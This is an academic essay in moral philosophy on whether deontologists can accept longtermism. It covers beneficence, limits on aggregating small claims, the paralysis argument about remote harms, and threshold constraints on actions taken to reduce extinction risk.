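The inference from Hiroko to humanity is less secure. Suppose a passing comet will painlessly make everyone infertile, and nobody now alive wants children or minds if humanity ends. You can deflect the comet by pressing a button, without burdening anyone. If future lives provided the only reason to press it, the Non-Requiring View would allow you not to. Many people would find this at least as shocking as ignoring the drowning stranger. Bodily sovereignty cannot explain why refusing would be permissible, because pressing the button does not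 require anyone to become pregnant.

Frick could explain the reaction without assuming that the goodness of future lives can require us to act. If humanity is valuable for its own sake, that value might require us to press the button. So someone could agree with Mogensen about procreation and still believe in a duty to prevent extinction, though that duty would not grow stronger with the number of possible future people.

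The deaths that extinction would cause also provide reasons with requiring strength. In the two-programme case, these reasons favour A, and the future lives would at most make choosing B permissible. If B reduced the risk enough to save more living people than A, the government could be obliged to fund B for the sake of living people alone.

Miserable future lives complicate this if they provide reasons with requiring strength, as they do on one version of Mogensen's view. Suppose one future life in a thousand would be miserable, so that Programme B leads to 100,000 such lives in expectation. The happy lives could justify allowing the miserable ones. Mogensen counts this as an advantage over a view discussed by McMahan, on which good things can offset bad things only within the same person's life. That view would seem to oblige us to end all sentient life or greatly reduce future populations.

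Mogensen's version avoids that obligation but doesn't replace it with an obligation to ensure that humanity survives. In the comet case, where no living person has an interest in the outcome, only the miserable future lives would have requiring strength, and they would count against pressing the button. The happy lives would make it permissible to let humanity continue. But unless we also had a reason like Frick's, we would need a justification for letting humanity survive but not for letting it end.

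## Limits on adding up small claims across future people

If beneficence leaves people a choice, a government may fund Programme B even if it has no duty to. But deontologists who restrict aggregation may have to say that the government must not fund it. Aggregation means adding up different people's claims so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. The case for B depends on aggregation because B gives each of a vast number of people only a tiny chance of benefiting.

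### The Transmitter Room

The standard argument for restricting how we add up small claims is Scanlon's Transmitter Room case, in which rescuing a man named Jones from electric shocks would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Many people think we ought to rescue him even if a billion viewers would miss the last hour.

Full aggregation conflicts with this judgement, because if we can always add up claims, a large enough audience outweighs Jones. On a view with no aggregation, we compare people one at a time and satisfy the strongest single claim, so we free Jones. But as Francis (2024) points out in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, this view also prevents us from saying that sparing a million people a broken left leg matters more than sparing one person two broken legs.

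Partial aggregation is a compromise, and its best-known version is Voorhoeve's rule that claims add up only if they are relevant to the strongest competing claim. Under this rule, we may save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one from death, but no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives two reasons for limits on adding up small claims. It is a mistake to treat the viewers' small disappointments as one enormous complaint, because nobody suffers the sum of them. It also seems disrespectful to Jones to weigh minor annoyances against an hour of agony.

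Mogensen argues in *Staking our future* that leaving Jones to suffer may nevertheless be the better outcome. Sparing a large group pain slightly milder than Jones's would be better than sparing Jones. Sparing a much larger group slightly milder pain than that would be better still. Enough such steps lead to a huge audience that wants to see the end of a match. If "better than" is transitive, letting the audience watch is better than sparing Jones.

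Mogensen argues that the same steps don't show that we ought to leave him there, because "ought" is not transitive in this way. He uses an example from Frick and Frances Kamm. A train is about to kill five people. We ought to divert it towards one person, killing her, rather than let it kill the five. We ought to let it kill the five rather than push her into its path, which would stop the train but leave her with a life barely worth living. Yet it is false that we ought to divert the train and kill her rather than push her, because pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

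A deontologist can agree that B has by far the better prospects and still think we ought to choose A. But future lives are not trivial benefits, so the Transmitter Room case alone gives her no reason to choose A.

### A minute chance for each person

If we discount each person's claim by the probability that we will help them before we compare claims, a one-in-a-million chance of a great benefit becomes as weak a claim as a trivial benefit. Greaves and MacAskill themselves noted this threat to longtermism in 2019.

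Curran gives the example of Arthur, a philanthropist who can either pay for treatment that is almost certain to save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research would save 50 people, about 40 more than the treatment. But it would lower each citizen's risk of death by only one in two million, while each patient will certainly die without treatment.

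This way of comparing claims is called *ex ante*, because it uses each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The two-programme case looks like this from the *ex ante* perspective, leaving aside whether people who may never exist have claims at all:

| | Number of people | Improvement in each person's chance | Lives, in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rescued under A | 20,000 | from 0 to 1 | 20,000 |
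| Living people under B | 8 billion | one in a million | 8,000 |
| Future people under B | 10^14 | at most one in a million | 100 million |

The figure for future people is too high because it is based on a fixed group who will all exist if humanity survives. Even if humanity does survive, any particular possible person is very unlikely to be born, so B improves that person's chances by far less than one in a million.

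Without aggregation, we compare one person's claim to certain rescue with another's claim to a one-in-a-million chance of rescue, so we should choose A even if it saves only one person. Partial aggregation gives the same result if the small claims are irrelevant to the large ones. To show that they are, Curran uses what she calls the sacrifice test, which she adapts from an idea of Voorhoeve's. Your claim is relevant to a stranger's only if you would be permitted to put yourself first when the two conflict. For example, you may refuse to lose your legs to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache to save it.

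Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. If he crossed to help her, he would run a tiny risk of being hit by a car. Most people think he must cross. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death, like a headache, is irrelevant when someone else faces near-certain death.

Harry's case may not support such a general conclusion. Suppose that saving the child required 10 million people each to cross such a road, at a one-in-a-million risk of death. About ten of them would die. Any one of them would have to cross if that alone could save her, but it is hard to believe that all 10 million should. Perhaps Harry's claim does count, but he must cross because it is much weaker than the child's.

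If Curran is right, the claims of the 8 billion living people are irrelevant too, so even the 8,000 of them B would save in expectation don't count in its favor. A would still take priority over a one-in-100,000 reduction in risk, even though that reduction would save more living people in expectation, because it would improve each person's chance so little. Earlier arguments allowed deontologists to support work against extinction for the sake of living people, and Curran's argument removes much of that support.

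But it does so only if we can identify A's beneficiaries in advance. Bednets usually save people we cannot identify. If the 20,000 are scattered among 200 million people, each person's chance of being saved by A is only one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the chance B offers but far from certainty, so it is much less clear that B's claims would be irrelevant to claims of that size. *Ex ante* limits on aggregation therefore favour surgery for known patients over both bednets and longtermist projects.

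### Small benefits and small chances

In *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, Heikkinen (2022) distinguishes two ways longtermism depends on aggregation. In his first case, Lisa has $1 million for medical treatment. She can either save one person's life or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for at least a million people over hundreds of years. Heikkinen thinks that a strong longtermist must favour the foundation, and that anyone who restricts aggregation must favour the one patient.

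The foundation reliably provides small benefits, so this case doesn't need probabilities. Heikkinen suggests that humanity's survival may be similar. He says existing is plausibly a benefit, but a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty, so preventing extinction would give a huge number of people a moderate benefit.

The comparison between existing and being relieved of a minor ailment is doubtful, because someone who exists receives a whole life, which seems closer in importance to a rescue. The sacrifice test cannot settle the matter, since nobody can give up having existed to save a stranger. A partial aggregationist could accept Heikkinen's ranking and still hold that lives are important enough to add up.

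In the second case, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to extremely poor families, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety. Giving to GiveDirectly would substantially help about a thousand households, while giving to the institute would have a very small chance of greatly improving an enormous number of future lives. Heikkinen thinks Sarah should choose GiveDirectly, even though the benefits here are large and the chances small, as in Curran's argument.

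He defends *ex ante* comparison with a vaccination case from Frick. A million children will die unless they all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine is 99% effective, so 10,000 children will die, but nobody can predict which. Another protects every child against the disease but kills those with a certain gene, and doctors know which 10,000 children have it. The death toll is the same, yet the first vaccine seems clearly preferable because it exposes each child to a 1% risk, while the second is certain to kill some of them.

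Greaves and MacAskill objected in 2019 that we are sometimes obliged to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though our contribution barely benefits any other person. Heikkinen answers that small claims can create duties when no stronger claim competes with them. You may be obliged to vote on an ordinary day, but not if you would have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. Similarly, a government could fund B with money it would otherwise spend on fireworks, but not while the 20,000 were waiting for rescue.

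### Judging claims by their outcome

One could instead judge claims *ex post*, by what will happen to people rather than by each person's prospects. If a policy will kill someone, a claim against death counts on this view even if nobody knows whose it is. Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death for each of 8 billion people by one in a million, and these risks are independent. We can be practically certain that the treatment will save about 8,000 people. Their claims are as serious as those of the people under A, so no limit on aggregation excludes them.

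Extinction is different because it kills everyone or nobody. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* (Moreno, 2022) illustrates the difference with two groups of 1,000 people. The first group is on a ship, and we can lower its chance of sinking by 0.1 percentage points. The second group has a deadly disease, and we can lower each patient's separate risk of dying by the same amount. Both actions save one person in expectation, but the chance that we save anyone is 0.1% for the ship and about 63% for the patients.

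Programme B resembles the ship. It has a 99.9999% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. Curran therefore thinks B's claims remain tiny even *ex post*. In her own example, Arthur can't tell the ten patients that helping them would leave fifty other people to die, because he is almost certain that it would leave nobody to die. In her view, an expected number of lives matters morally only when it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen.

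Arthur could still tell the patients that helping them would leave a small extra chance of 100 million deaths. The dispute is over whether this reason is good enough. That he will probably save nobody doesn't settle it, since people buy fire extinguishers knowing they will probably never use them.

Moreno reaches a similar conclusion from a stricter starting point. She follows John Taurek, who denied that it is worse, from anyone's point of view, for five people to die than for one. Suppose five people each need a fifth of a drug supply, and David needs all of it. The philosopher Weyma Lübbe proposes that we toss a coin, since this gives each of the six the greatest chance of survival compatible with equal chances for all. When the stakes differ from person to person, Moreno thinks we should look for the strongest individual claims.

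This supports longtermism if we ignore our chance of helping each person, because so many people may live in the future that the person with the worst life, and the person we could benefit most, will very probably be among them. But our chance of helping any particular future person is minute, and discounting claims for it reverses the result. If the chances are independent, large numbers can still strengthen the case for longtermism *ex post*, because someone with a very strong claim will almost certainly benefit. Moreno argues that extinction and badly designed AI would affect all later people together, so longtermists can seldom use this argument. She tentatively favours focusing on the near and medium term, perhaps the next few centuries, when there will be many people whom we still have a realistic chance of helping. She would also support work on extinction risks that we can reduce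 substantially.

### One patient against millions

Mogensen objects that if guaranteed benefits always took priority over tiny chances of comparable benefits, we would have to treat one dying patient instead of vaccinating an entire population, even if the vaccine would save millions of lives. Each person's risk of catching the disease might be small, but without the vaccine many would certainly die of it. He finds it plausible that an identified life has some priority over a statistical one (the life of someone we will save but cannot name), but extremely implausible that this priority is absolute.

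Francis makes the objection more precise with a case in which a lottery will select 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian named Ted. Each New Yorker faces a one-in-10,000 risk and Ted faces certain death, so a strict *ex ante* view favours saving Ted, which Francis considers plainly false.

A strong non-aggregationist has a partial answer. Before anyone knows who will need help, a policy of saving the greater number gives everyone a better chance of survival, so they can all agree to it for their own sakes without assuming that more deaths are worse than fewer. But as Moreno concedes, living people could not make such an agreement with future generations, because the living already know that they would lose by it.

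Judging claims *ex post* resolves the New York lottery case, since 800 people will certainly die. It does not help when there is only a small chance that anyone will die. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million inhabitants of a city. A government can either protect the city or treat one patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 people in expectation, yet her reasoning favours treating Donald whether claims are judged *ex ante* or *ex post*. She admits that this is hard to accept.

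Her main reply is that we should assess programmes of protection as a whole. A government that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save lives eventually, although each measure will probably save none. She doubts that longtermists can say the same, because they would need an impractical number of measures, each with a tiny effect. She also notes that the probabilities of success are low for different reasons. We know how to evacuate a city and are unsure only whether the volcano will erupt, but we often have little idea whether anything we do now will affect the distant future.

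The reply has odd results, some of which Curran acknowledges. A useless measure can be justified as part of a successful programme if it is cheap and harmless enough. Suppose also that the risk of extinction this century is one in six, Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes. A programme that removed the entire risk would have a five-in-six chance of saving nobody. But it would spare each living person a one-in-six risk of death, and nobody is required to take that risk to save a stranger, so these claims pass the sacrifice test. A government could then fund the whole programme while rejecting each part that reduces the risk by one in a million.

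Francis rejects both standard views. His objection to *ex post* views starts with a lottery of 100 million tickets, in which 99 million people hold one ticket each and the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. On an *ex post* view, we must stop the lottery because a death is 99% likely, and the broken fingers are irrelevant. But if Bill alone held a ticket, it would surely be permissible to prevent the broken fingers instead, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk is the same in both cases, so on the *ex post* view the strength of his claim depends on how many others share his position, which respect for separate persons was supposed to rule out.

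His alternative is to count small risks of death as relevant when weighed against certain death, but to discount them for their improbability when adding them up. We would then protect 8 million New Yorkers from a one-in-10,000 chance that all of them die, which saves 800 people in expectation, instead of saving 100 Texans for certain.

For the two programmes, this means that B's 8,000 living people count again, but they are not enough to outweigh A's 20,000. The result then depends on the 100 million expected future lives, which would count towards B if missing out on existence were a loss serious enough to be relevant to death, but not if it is no loss to anyone. The case for a programme to prevent a permanent tyranny would be stronger, since torture and enslavement are clearly serious enough, though the non-identity problem still makes it hard to say whom the programme benefits. Curran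 sets that problem aside to show that her argument works even if future people have ordinary claims to help.

### Whether an impersonal reason escapes the limit

These limits apply to people's claims, so they don't restrict impersonal reasons, which are nobody's claims. Curran's contractualist cannot use impersonal reasons, because contractualists let people object to a principle only because of how it affects them. Other deontologists can compare claims under whatever limit they accept, then add the impersonal reason.

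If they do, the limit has almost no effect on the choice. Even if all the small claims under B count for nothing, B scores 100,000,000*w*, where *w* is the weight of a new life, and A scores 20,000. B wins if *w* is above 0.0002, compared with 0.00012 before.

Whether this is legitimate depends on why one limits aggregation. If one limits it because nobody experiences the sum of many people's losses, that is no objection to an impersonal reason, which doesn't require anyone to experience the sum. If one limits it out of respect for the person with most at stake, the objection remains. The people whom only A would save could complain that the government let them die for something it owed to nobody and will almost certainly not achieve.

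The enjoyment of football viewers is also good. If we have an impersonal reason to promote what is good, and each unit of good has a fixed weight, a large enough audience will still outweigh Jones. Seth Lazar raised this problem for Frick, who accepts that claims are only part of morality. Frick uses separate reasons to promote well-being to explain why we should save many statistical lives instead of one identified life, and agrees that these reasons need their own limit. Francis replies that if we can find a limit that gives the right answers, we no longer need a separate comparison of claims.

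Heikkinen also relies on Frick's pluralism to avoid prioritizing one identified life over any number of statistical ones. He therefore has to stipulate that Sarah's gift to AI research has a higher expected value than her gift to poor families, but not overwhelmingly higher. This concedes a lot to strong longtermists, who think the difference is overwhelming.

A deontologist could restrict the impersonal reason to the creation of new lives, which would exclude the viewers' pleasure. But it would be strange to have a reason to create someone who will enjoy football and no reason to let an existing person enjoy it. A more natural approach is to restrict the reason to goods serious enough to compare with what the other side would lose. Whole lives would then count against the 20,000 deaths, but the pleasure of watching a match would not count against Jones's pain. This is partial aggregation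 applied to goods instead of claims. It protects Jones, but a large enough future could still outweigh what the people under A would lose.

Frick's other proposal, that humanity is valuable for its own sake, avoids the problem because it does not add up benefits to different people. The viewers' pleasure does not make humanity's survival more valuable, so one can accept the proposal without having to abandon Jones. But if the small claims of the living do not count, humanity's survival must be worth more than 20 billion rescues to justify B, rather than 12 billion, because the 8,000 living people B would save in expectation are no longer a reason to choose it.

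## Whether the constraint against harm leads to longtermism or to inaction

Most arguments that could lead a deontologist to longtermism add something to her constraints, such as a duty of beneficence or a reason to create good lives. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, start from the constraint against doing harm, which she already accepts. They argue that our everyday acts cause so much unforeseeable harm in the long run that, under this constraint, we must either do as little as possible or devote our lives to improving the far future.

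### How an errand causes deaths

If you drive to the supermarket to buy milk, you slightly delay other drivers, and a few of the people you affect may conceive a child that day. As in the non-identity problem, a delay of even a few milliseconds will probably give them a different child. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has altered the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. A single drive may not affect that many days at once, but changing one day of someone's life tends to change later days too, and the argument requires only a significant chance of changing a conception.

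The new child will grow up to drive, have children and disrupt other people's schedules in turn. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so a hundred motorists will have about one fatal accident. Eventually, some people will die young who would have had long lives if you had stayed at home, and others will live because the driver who would have killed them never existed. MacAskill and Mogensen think your acts could cause and prevent thousands or even millions of fatal accidents, and you have no reason to expect either number to be larger.

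### Why staying still scores higher

In an example by Philippa Foot, you are driving to rescue five people from a rising tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must not do this. One explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. But as Shelly Kagan noted, driving on would also actively save five people, so to explain the judgement we need a second asymmetry, that our reasons against doing harm are stronger than our reasons to do an equal amount of good.

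MacAskill and Mogensen add that good we do ourselves counts for no more than good we allow. Suppose you can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. You should clearly let the other person have it, even though you would save nobody yourself.

Suppose that your drive will eventually cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000 others, and that a harm you do counts twice as much as a harm you allow or a benefit of the same size. If you stay still, the 1,000 people the drive would have killed will live and the 1,000 it would have saved will die, but you will only have allowed those deaths.

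| | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 people who live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the supermarket | −2,000 | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Stay still | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |

The milk is worth far less than one life, so you should stay still. Counting killing twice as much as saving is also modest, since anyone who refuses to run over one person to save five must think killing counts more than five times as much. If it counts six times as much, the drive scores −5,000.

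MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, the chances are about even, and you get a dollar for rolling. It seems clear that a deontologist should not roll them.

The constraint against harm counts against good deeds with near-term benefits just as it does against errands. When you save a child, you become partly responsible for the effects of everything she and her descendants do. If each rescue under Programme A had the same indirect effects as the drive, the programme would save 20,000 people but lose 20 million points for its indirect harms, and a government that followed this reasoning would have to let them die.

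MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to argue that some part of ordinary deontology has to change. They note a precedent in Jain ethics, in which the ideal death is to sit motionless until one starves, to avoid harming any living thing. Sealing yourself in a bomb shelter in Utah would let you be active without disturbing anyone, but buying the shelter, traveling to it and stocking it with food would disturb people first.

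### Escaping by working for the far future

The argument so far weighs near-term benefits, such as milk or a rescue, against long-term harms. MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred way to avoid inaction is to choose acts whose intended benefits are also long-term. In Rhys Southan's summary, they claim that causing both harms and benefits can be at least as good as doing nothing if the benefits are much larger, and that only tireless work to improve the long-run future reliably produces benefits large enough.

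Suppose you drive to a laboratory instead of the supermarket and work on preventing pandemics that could cause human extinction. The trip has the same indirect effects as before, so it starts with a score of −1,000. If your work lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, it secures 10,000 of the 10^14 expected future lives. Counting each of those lives fully brings the total to +9,000, which is better than staying still.

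This does not permit you to run an unrelated errand on the way home. Going to the laboratory and then buying milk would score 8,000, which is 1,000 less than going to the laboratory alone. You may buy milk only if you need it to keep working. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this implication, writing that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They point out that consequentialism is just as demanding, and say they have never seen much merit in objecting to it on those grounds. The published version, *The Paralysis Argument*, also describes this as the most promising response.

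Whether the benefits are large enough depends on how much the work lowers the risk, how many deaths a trip causes, and how large the future is. Greaves and MacAskill expect a $10,000 donation to lower the risk by one in ten billion, which is a lot to expect from one day's work. MacAskill and Mogensen consider it possible that a trip causes a million deaths and prevents a million. In that case, even a reduction this large would make up for only 1% of the trip's negative score. A larger future would make the work more valuable, but it might also contain more indirect harms.

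Avoiding inaction in this way also depends on how much weight new lives get. At a weight of 0.01, the 10,000 lives are worth 100 points and the trip scores −900. At a weight of zero, preventing extinction can offset the harms only by saving people who would exist anyway. Improving later people's lives might still offset the harms, and MacAskill and Mogensen mention work on climate change as an example.

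Preventing extinction could do enormous harm. If you are responsible for a crash because you changed who was born, you also seem responsible for what later generations do to one another if you helped bring them into existence. Suppose the future will be either very good or equally bad. If harms count twice as much as benefits, the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms only if the chance of a bad future is below one in three, or below one in seven if harms count six times as much. A deontologist could reply that we don't harm people by causing them to exist if their lives are worth living. But many of the lives in the bad future would not be worth living, and MacAskill and Mogensen note that many deontologists reject the comparative account of harm on which this reply depends.

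### Whether a constraint allows offsetting

In the example, the trip to the laboratory is better than staying still because all its harms and benefits are combined into one total. MacAskill and Mogensen take this approach from Seth Lazar, who ranks outcomes by how strongly an agent's moral reasons favour them and then takes a probability-weighted average. The constraint works by giving harms extra weight in the ranking, so a large enough benefit can always outweigh them.

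Even deontologists who think enough good can override a constraint don't usually think we can make up for harming one person by benefiting another. A reckless driver who kills a pedestrian doesn't cancel the wrong by donating enough to save two children from malaria.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, uses two cases to separate acceptable from unacceptable offsetting. Anna's factory releases more toxic waste into a river, but she installs equipment that removes an equal amount at the same time. People living by the river face the same risk as before, so Anna does not violate the constraint against harm. Clara uses an app to balance the risks she imposes on others. She endangers pedestrians by driving more, and compensates by lowering the risk that she contributes to exploitative working conditions for other people. Unruh thinks the constraint still counts against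 Clara's driving, because the pedestrians face a greater risk and get nothing in return.

On this view, we may not balance a greater risk to one person against a smaller risk to another, or even one kind of risk against another for the same person. If Anna released more waste and fought air pollution instead of cleaning the water, she would still increase her neighbours' risk of poisoning.

Work to prevent extinction resembles Clara's offsetting. A pedestrian who dies in 2250 because of your trip to the laboratory gains nothing from the extra chance that people will exist in later centuries. The work therefore doesn't remove her complaint, and it could justify the trip only if its benefits were large enough to override the constraint. For a deontologist who would kill one person to save 1,000 but not to save fewer, a trip that causes 1,000 deaths would have to save a million people. For someone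 who thinks the constraint is absolute, no number of lives saved could justify the trip, so the argument leads to inaction rather than longtermism.

### Whether staying still avoids doing harm

A deontologist might argue that staying still can do harm, not just allow it. In a case by Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, you kill her. Bennett's theory also implies that you make something happen if it depends on your keeping exactly still. If you never leave your chair, history will take a different course than if you had, so you seem to make that happen too.

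MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on your keeping still even if no single event in it does. They also use a well-known objection to Bennett, in which Henry lies still in a sealed room while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off an explosion that kills Bill. Bennett's theory implies that Henry killed Bill, but that sounds wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not sure what makes the earthquake case different.

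Even if staying still does count as doing harm, so that the deontologist has no duty to stay still, she faces extreme demands on behalf of the future. Unruh points out that someone who can't avoid doing harm should presumably do as little as possible. In practice, the deontologist would have to spend her life trying to reduce future harm, which would be about as demanding as the morality she hoped to avoid.

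### Whether such remote harms count

A more natural objection is that the victims of distant car crashes are too far removed from a trip to buy milk. James Lenman argues that we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that no fixed probability threshold separates the effects we may ignore from the rest. If one did, we could ignore a chance just below it of killing a million people as easily as the same chance of killing one.

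Unruh agrees that the constraint covers only harms that are foreseeable or sufficiently direct, but she doesn't think this limit solves the problem. If you pour an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous, you can't foresee who will drink from the well or when. But you can foresee that you will poison someone, so the constraint surely gives you a reason not to do it. Similarly, a driver who accepts the facts about conception can foresee that her trip will probably lead to some deaths.

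The harms also remain relevant when they come about through other people's choices or long causal chains. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing they will be used on civilians. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator would do the killing. They also imagine a magician's box with a button and millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If you press the button, someone in the front row will die, and you will have killed that person, however complicated the machinery is.

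One might instead appeal to a right to impose small risks. Unruh thinks we have some such right, because our bodies and belongings would hardly be ours if we could never use a stove or a car without permission. But this right covers only acts that will probably harm nobody, and an errand with thousands of indirect victims is almost certain to harm someone.

In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell considers a narrower constraint, which he credits to David O'Brien. This constraint relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a harm we intend, or use as a means, is harder to justify than one we only foresee. Someone who drives to buy milk does not intend the distant crashes or use them to get the milk. If foreseen harms have the same weight as benefits, the 1,000 deaths and the 1,000 lives saved cancel out, and even the small benefit of the milk makes the trip worthwhile.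 The driver then has nothing to offset, so she needn't devote her life to the far future either.

Limiting the special constraint to intended harms has an implication that deontologists will find hard to accept. It would allow a driver to kill one person on a narrow path by driving over them to reach and save five others, since the driver neither intends the death nor uses it as a means. Chappell also mentions Howard Nye's 2014 paper *Chaos and Constraints*, which argues against using double effect here by comparing small harms used as means with larger harms that are side effects.

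Chappell suspects that deontological intuitions mostly respond to how vivid a victim is. We can picture the person on the path but not the victims of a crash in 2250. He suggests that if vividness is a poor reason for giving one death more weight than another, constraints that protect vivid victims may be no better supported than constraints that protect distant ones. To answer him, a deontologist needs a morally relevant difference between the two kinds of victim.

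### Changing who dies without raising anyone's risk

Unruh finds such a difference in how each act affects people's chances of suffering harm. In one of her examples, Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it is likely to fall on a passing car. In another, a rock is already on the rail, and Ann replaces it with an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall but will probably fall at a different time and hit someone else. If it does, Ann will have done harm to that person. But she increases the drivers' chances of suffering harm only in the first example.

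A trip to the supermarket is like replacing the rock. The trip might cause or prevent the early death of someone who will be alive in 200 years, through some unknowable chain of events. Since we have no reason to think either more likely, the trip does not raise that person's risk. Unruh (2023), *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, the 1,000 deaths in the numerical example no longer count double, so driving and staying still both score 0.

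This view gives the right results in cases that double effect handles badly. Someone who drives along the narrow path greatly raises the risk to the person on it, so the constraint applies in full. The enchanted dice also differ from the drive, because they threaten to kill someone whom no similar threat would otherwise endanger. And we can explain why running over the person on the path is worse than changing who dies in 2250, and the explanation doesn't depend on which victim is easier to picture.

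MacAskill and Mogensen reject a similar proposal because of an example by Frances Kamm. In the example, a town can buy an ambulance with a computer that makes it run people over whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance might improve everyone's chance of survival, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh replies that we should look at each kind of harm separately. The ambulance raises people's risk of being run over and killed, even if it lowers their overall risk of death. On this view, an ordinary ambulance that occasionally causes accidents would be acceptable if the town also trained its drivers well enough to prevent as many such accidents as the ambulance causes.

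The trip to buy milk still passes Unruh's test however finely we divide up harms. Almost any act could raise the risk of some very specific accident, but we know so little about the trip's distant effects that they are as likely to lower the risk of any particular sort of accident as to raise it.

A harder objection is that you know your errand will eventually kill somebody, even if you don't know whom. Unruh responds with a vaccination case. An officer can take vaccine from either of two storage units, each of which contains a few contaminated vials that cause the disease. Using the second unit would save her some paperwork and change who gets the contaminated vials, but it wouldn't change anyone's chance of getting one. It seems permissible for her to use the second unit.

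Unruh also imagines a demon who forces you either to drive to the supermarket or to fire at a sleeping stranger's hand with a gun that has so many chambers it is unlikely to go off. If the near-certainty of eventually causing a death mattered most, you should fire the gun, which seems wrong. In her view, knowing that some people will suffer because of what we do can support duties of precaution and compensation, but it doesn't forbid acts that leave everyone's risk unchanged.

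The arms trader is the hardest case for Unruh. If a competitor would certainly sell the dictator the same weapons otherwise, the trader doesn't raise the civilians' risk by making the sale, but it still seems worse for him to make it than to leave it to the competitor. Unruh discusses a similar case, in which someone else will shoot the victim if you don't, and suggests that we can't fully believe the victim has no chance of escape. That may explain part of our reaction. A deontologist could also object to knowingly helping a murderer, and that objection would apply to the trader but not to someone who buys milk.

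With that addition, Unruh's view removes both the duty to stay still and the need to justify our lives by working for the far future, while keeping the constraint in ordinary cases. Double effect also removes both, but it permits too much killing when the deaths are side effects. Unruh still thinks the constraint applies when we predictably raise future people's risks, as we do by emitting carbon. She suggests that governments and other groups may have limited obligations to create a safe and sustainable future, but denies that individuals must devote their lives to it.

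Programme A's unforeseeable effects do not raise anyone's risk either, so they no longer count against saving the 20,000. Programme B may still be better if future lives have enough weight, but the government does not need to fund it to make up for distant car crashes.

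## Constraints on what may be done to reduce existential risk

Programmes A and B both leave some people unrescued, but neither violates a side constraint. Other ways of reducing extinction risk would violate one. For example, an official might deceive the public about a threat, confine people who have committed no crime, read everyone's messages, expose bystanders to a dangerous experiment, or kill someone. Many deontologists allow such acts when enough is at stake, so they have to say how much is enough and whether future lives count towards it.

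### How future lives can dissolve a constraint

Threshold deontologists hold that a constraint may be broken once doing so would prevent enough harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be wrong to torture someone to save two lives but permissible to do it to save a thousand. The threshold can be the same for every constraint, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong, so that it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby.

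Suppose that morality permits killing an innocent person if doing so saves at least 10,000 lives, and that killing one such person would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. In expectation, the killing would save 8,000 living people, which is too few to justify it, but it would also make 100 million new lives possible. If making a new life possible matters *w* times as much as saving an existing person, the total benefit is 8,000 + 100,000,000*w*, which reaches 10,000 when *w* is 0.00002. Anyone who thinks that *w* is greater than this, or one fifty-thousandth, has to permit the killing.

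This deontologist keeps the constraint and the same threshold, and adds only a very weak reason to want future people to exist. At a weight of 0.00005, Programme B scores only 13,000, so she would still fund Programme A. But she would have to accept a killing that reduced the risk by as much as Programme B does.

A higher threshold protects the victim only if the expected future is small enough:

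| Lives needed to justify one killing | Critical *w* with 10^14 future lives | Critical *w* with 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 2 × 10^-15 |
| 1 million | about 0.01 | about 10^-12 |
| 1 billion | above 1, so the killing is wrong | about 10^-9 |
| 8 billion | above 1, so the killing is wrong | 8 × 10^-9 |

Valuing humanity for its own sake has a similar effect. If humanity's survival is worth more than 2 billion rescues, a one-in-a-million chance of securing it adds the equivalent of more than 2,000 rescues to the 8,000, which justifies the killing. For the same reason, a ceiling on the total value of future lives rules out the killing only if it is below 2 billion rescues.

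One could object to multiplying by the probability, since the victim will almost certainly die for nothing. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, notes that deontologists who give constraints a finite weight can handle risk by calculating expected value, as Seth Lazar does. But he thinks this gives up most of what made deontology distinctive. The alternative is to allow breaking a constraint only when doing so will probably prevent a catastrophe. That would forbid killing the victim here, but it would also forbid killing one person for a 10% chance of saving all 8 billion.

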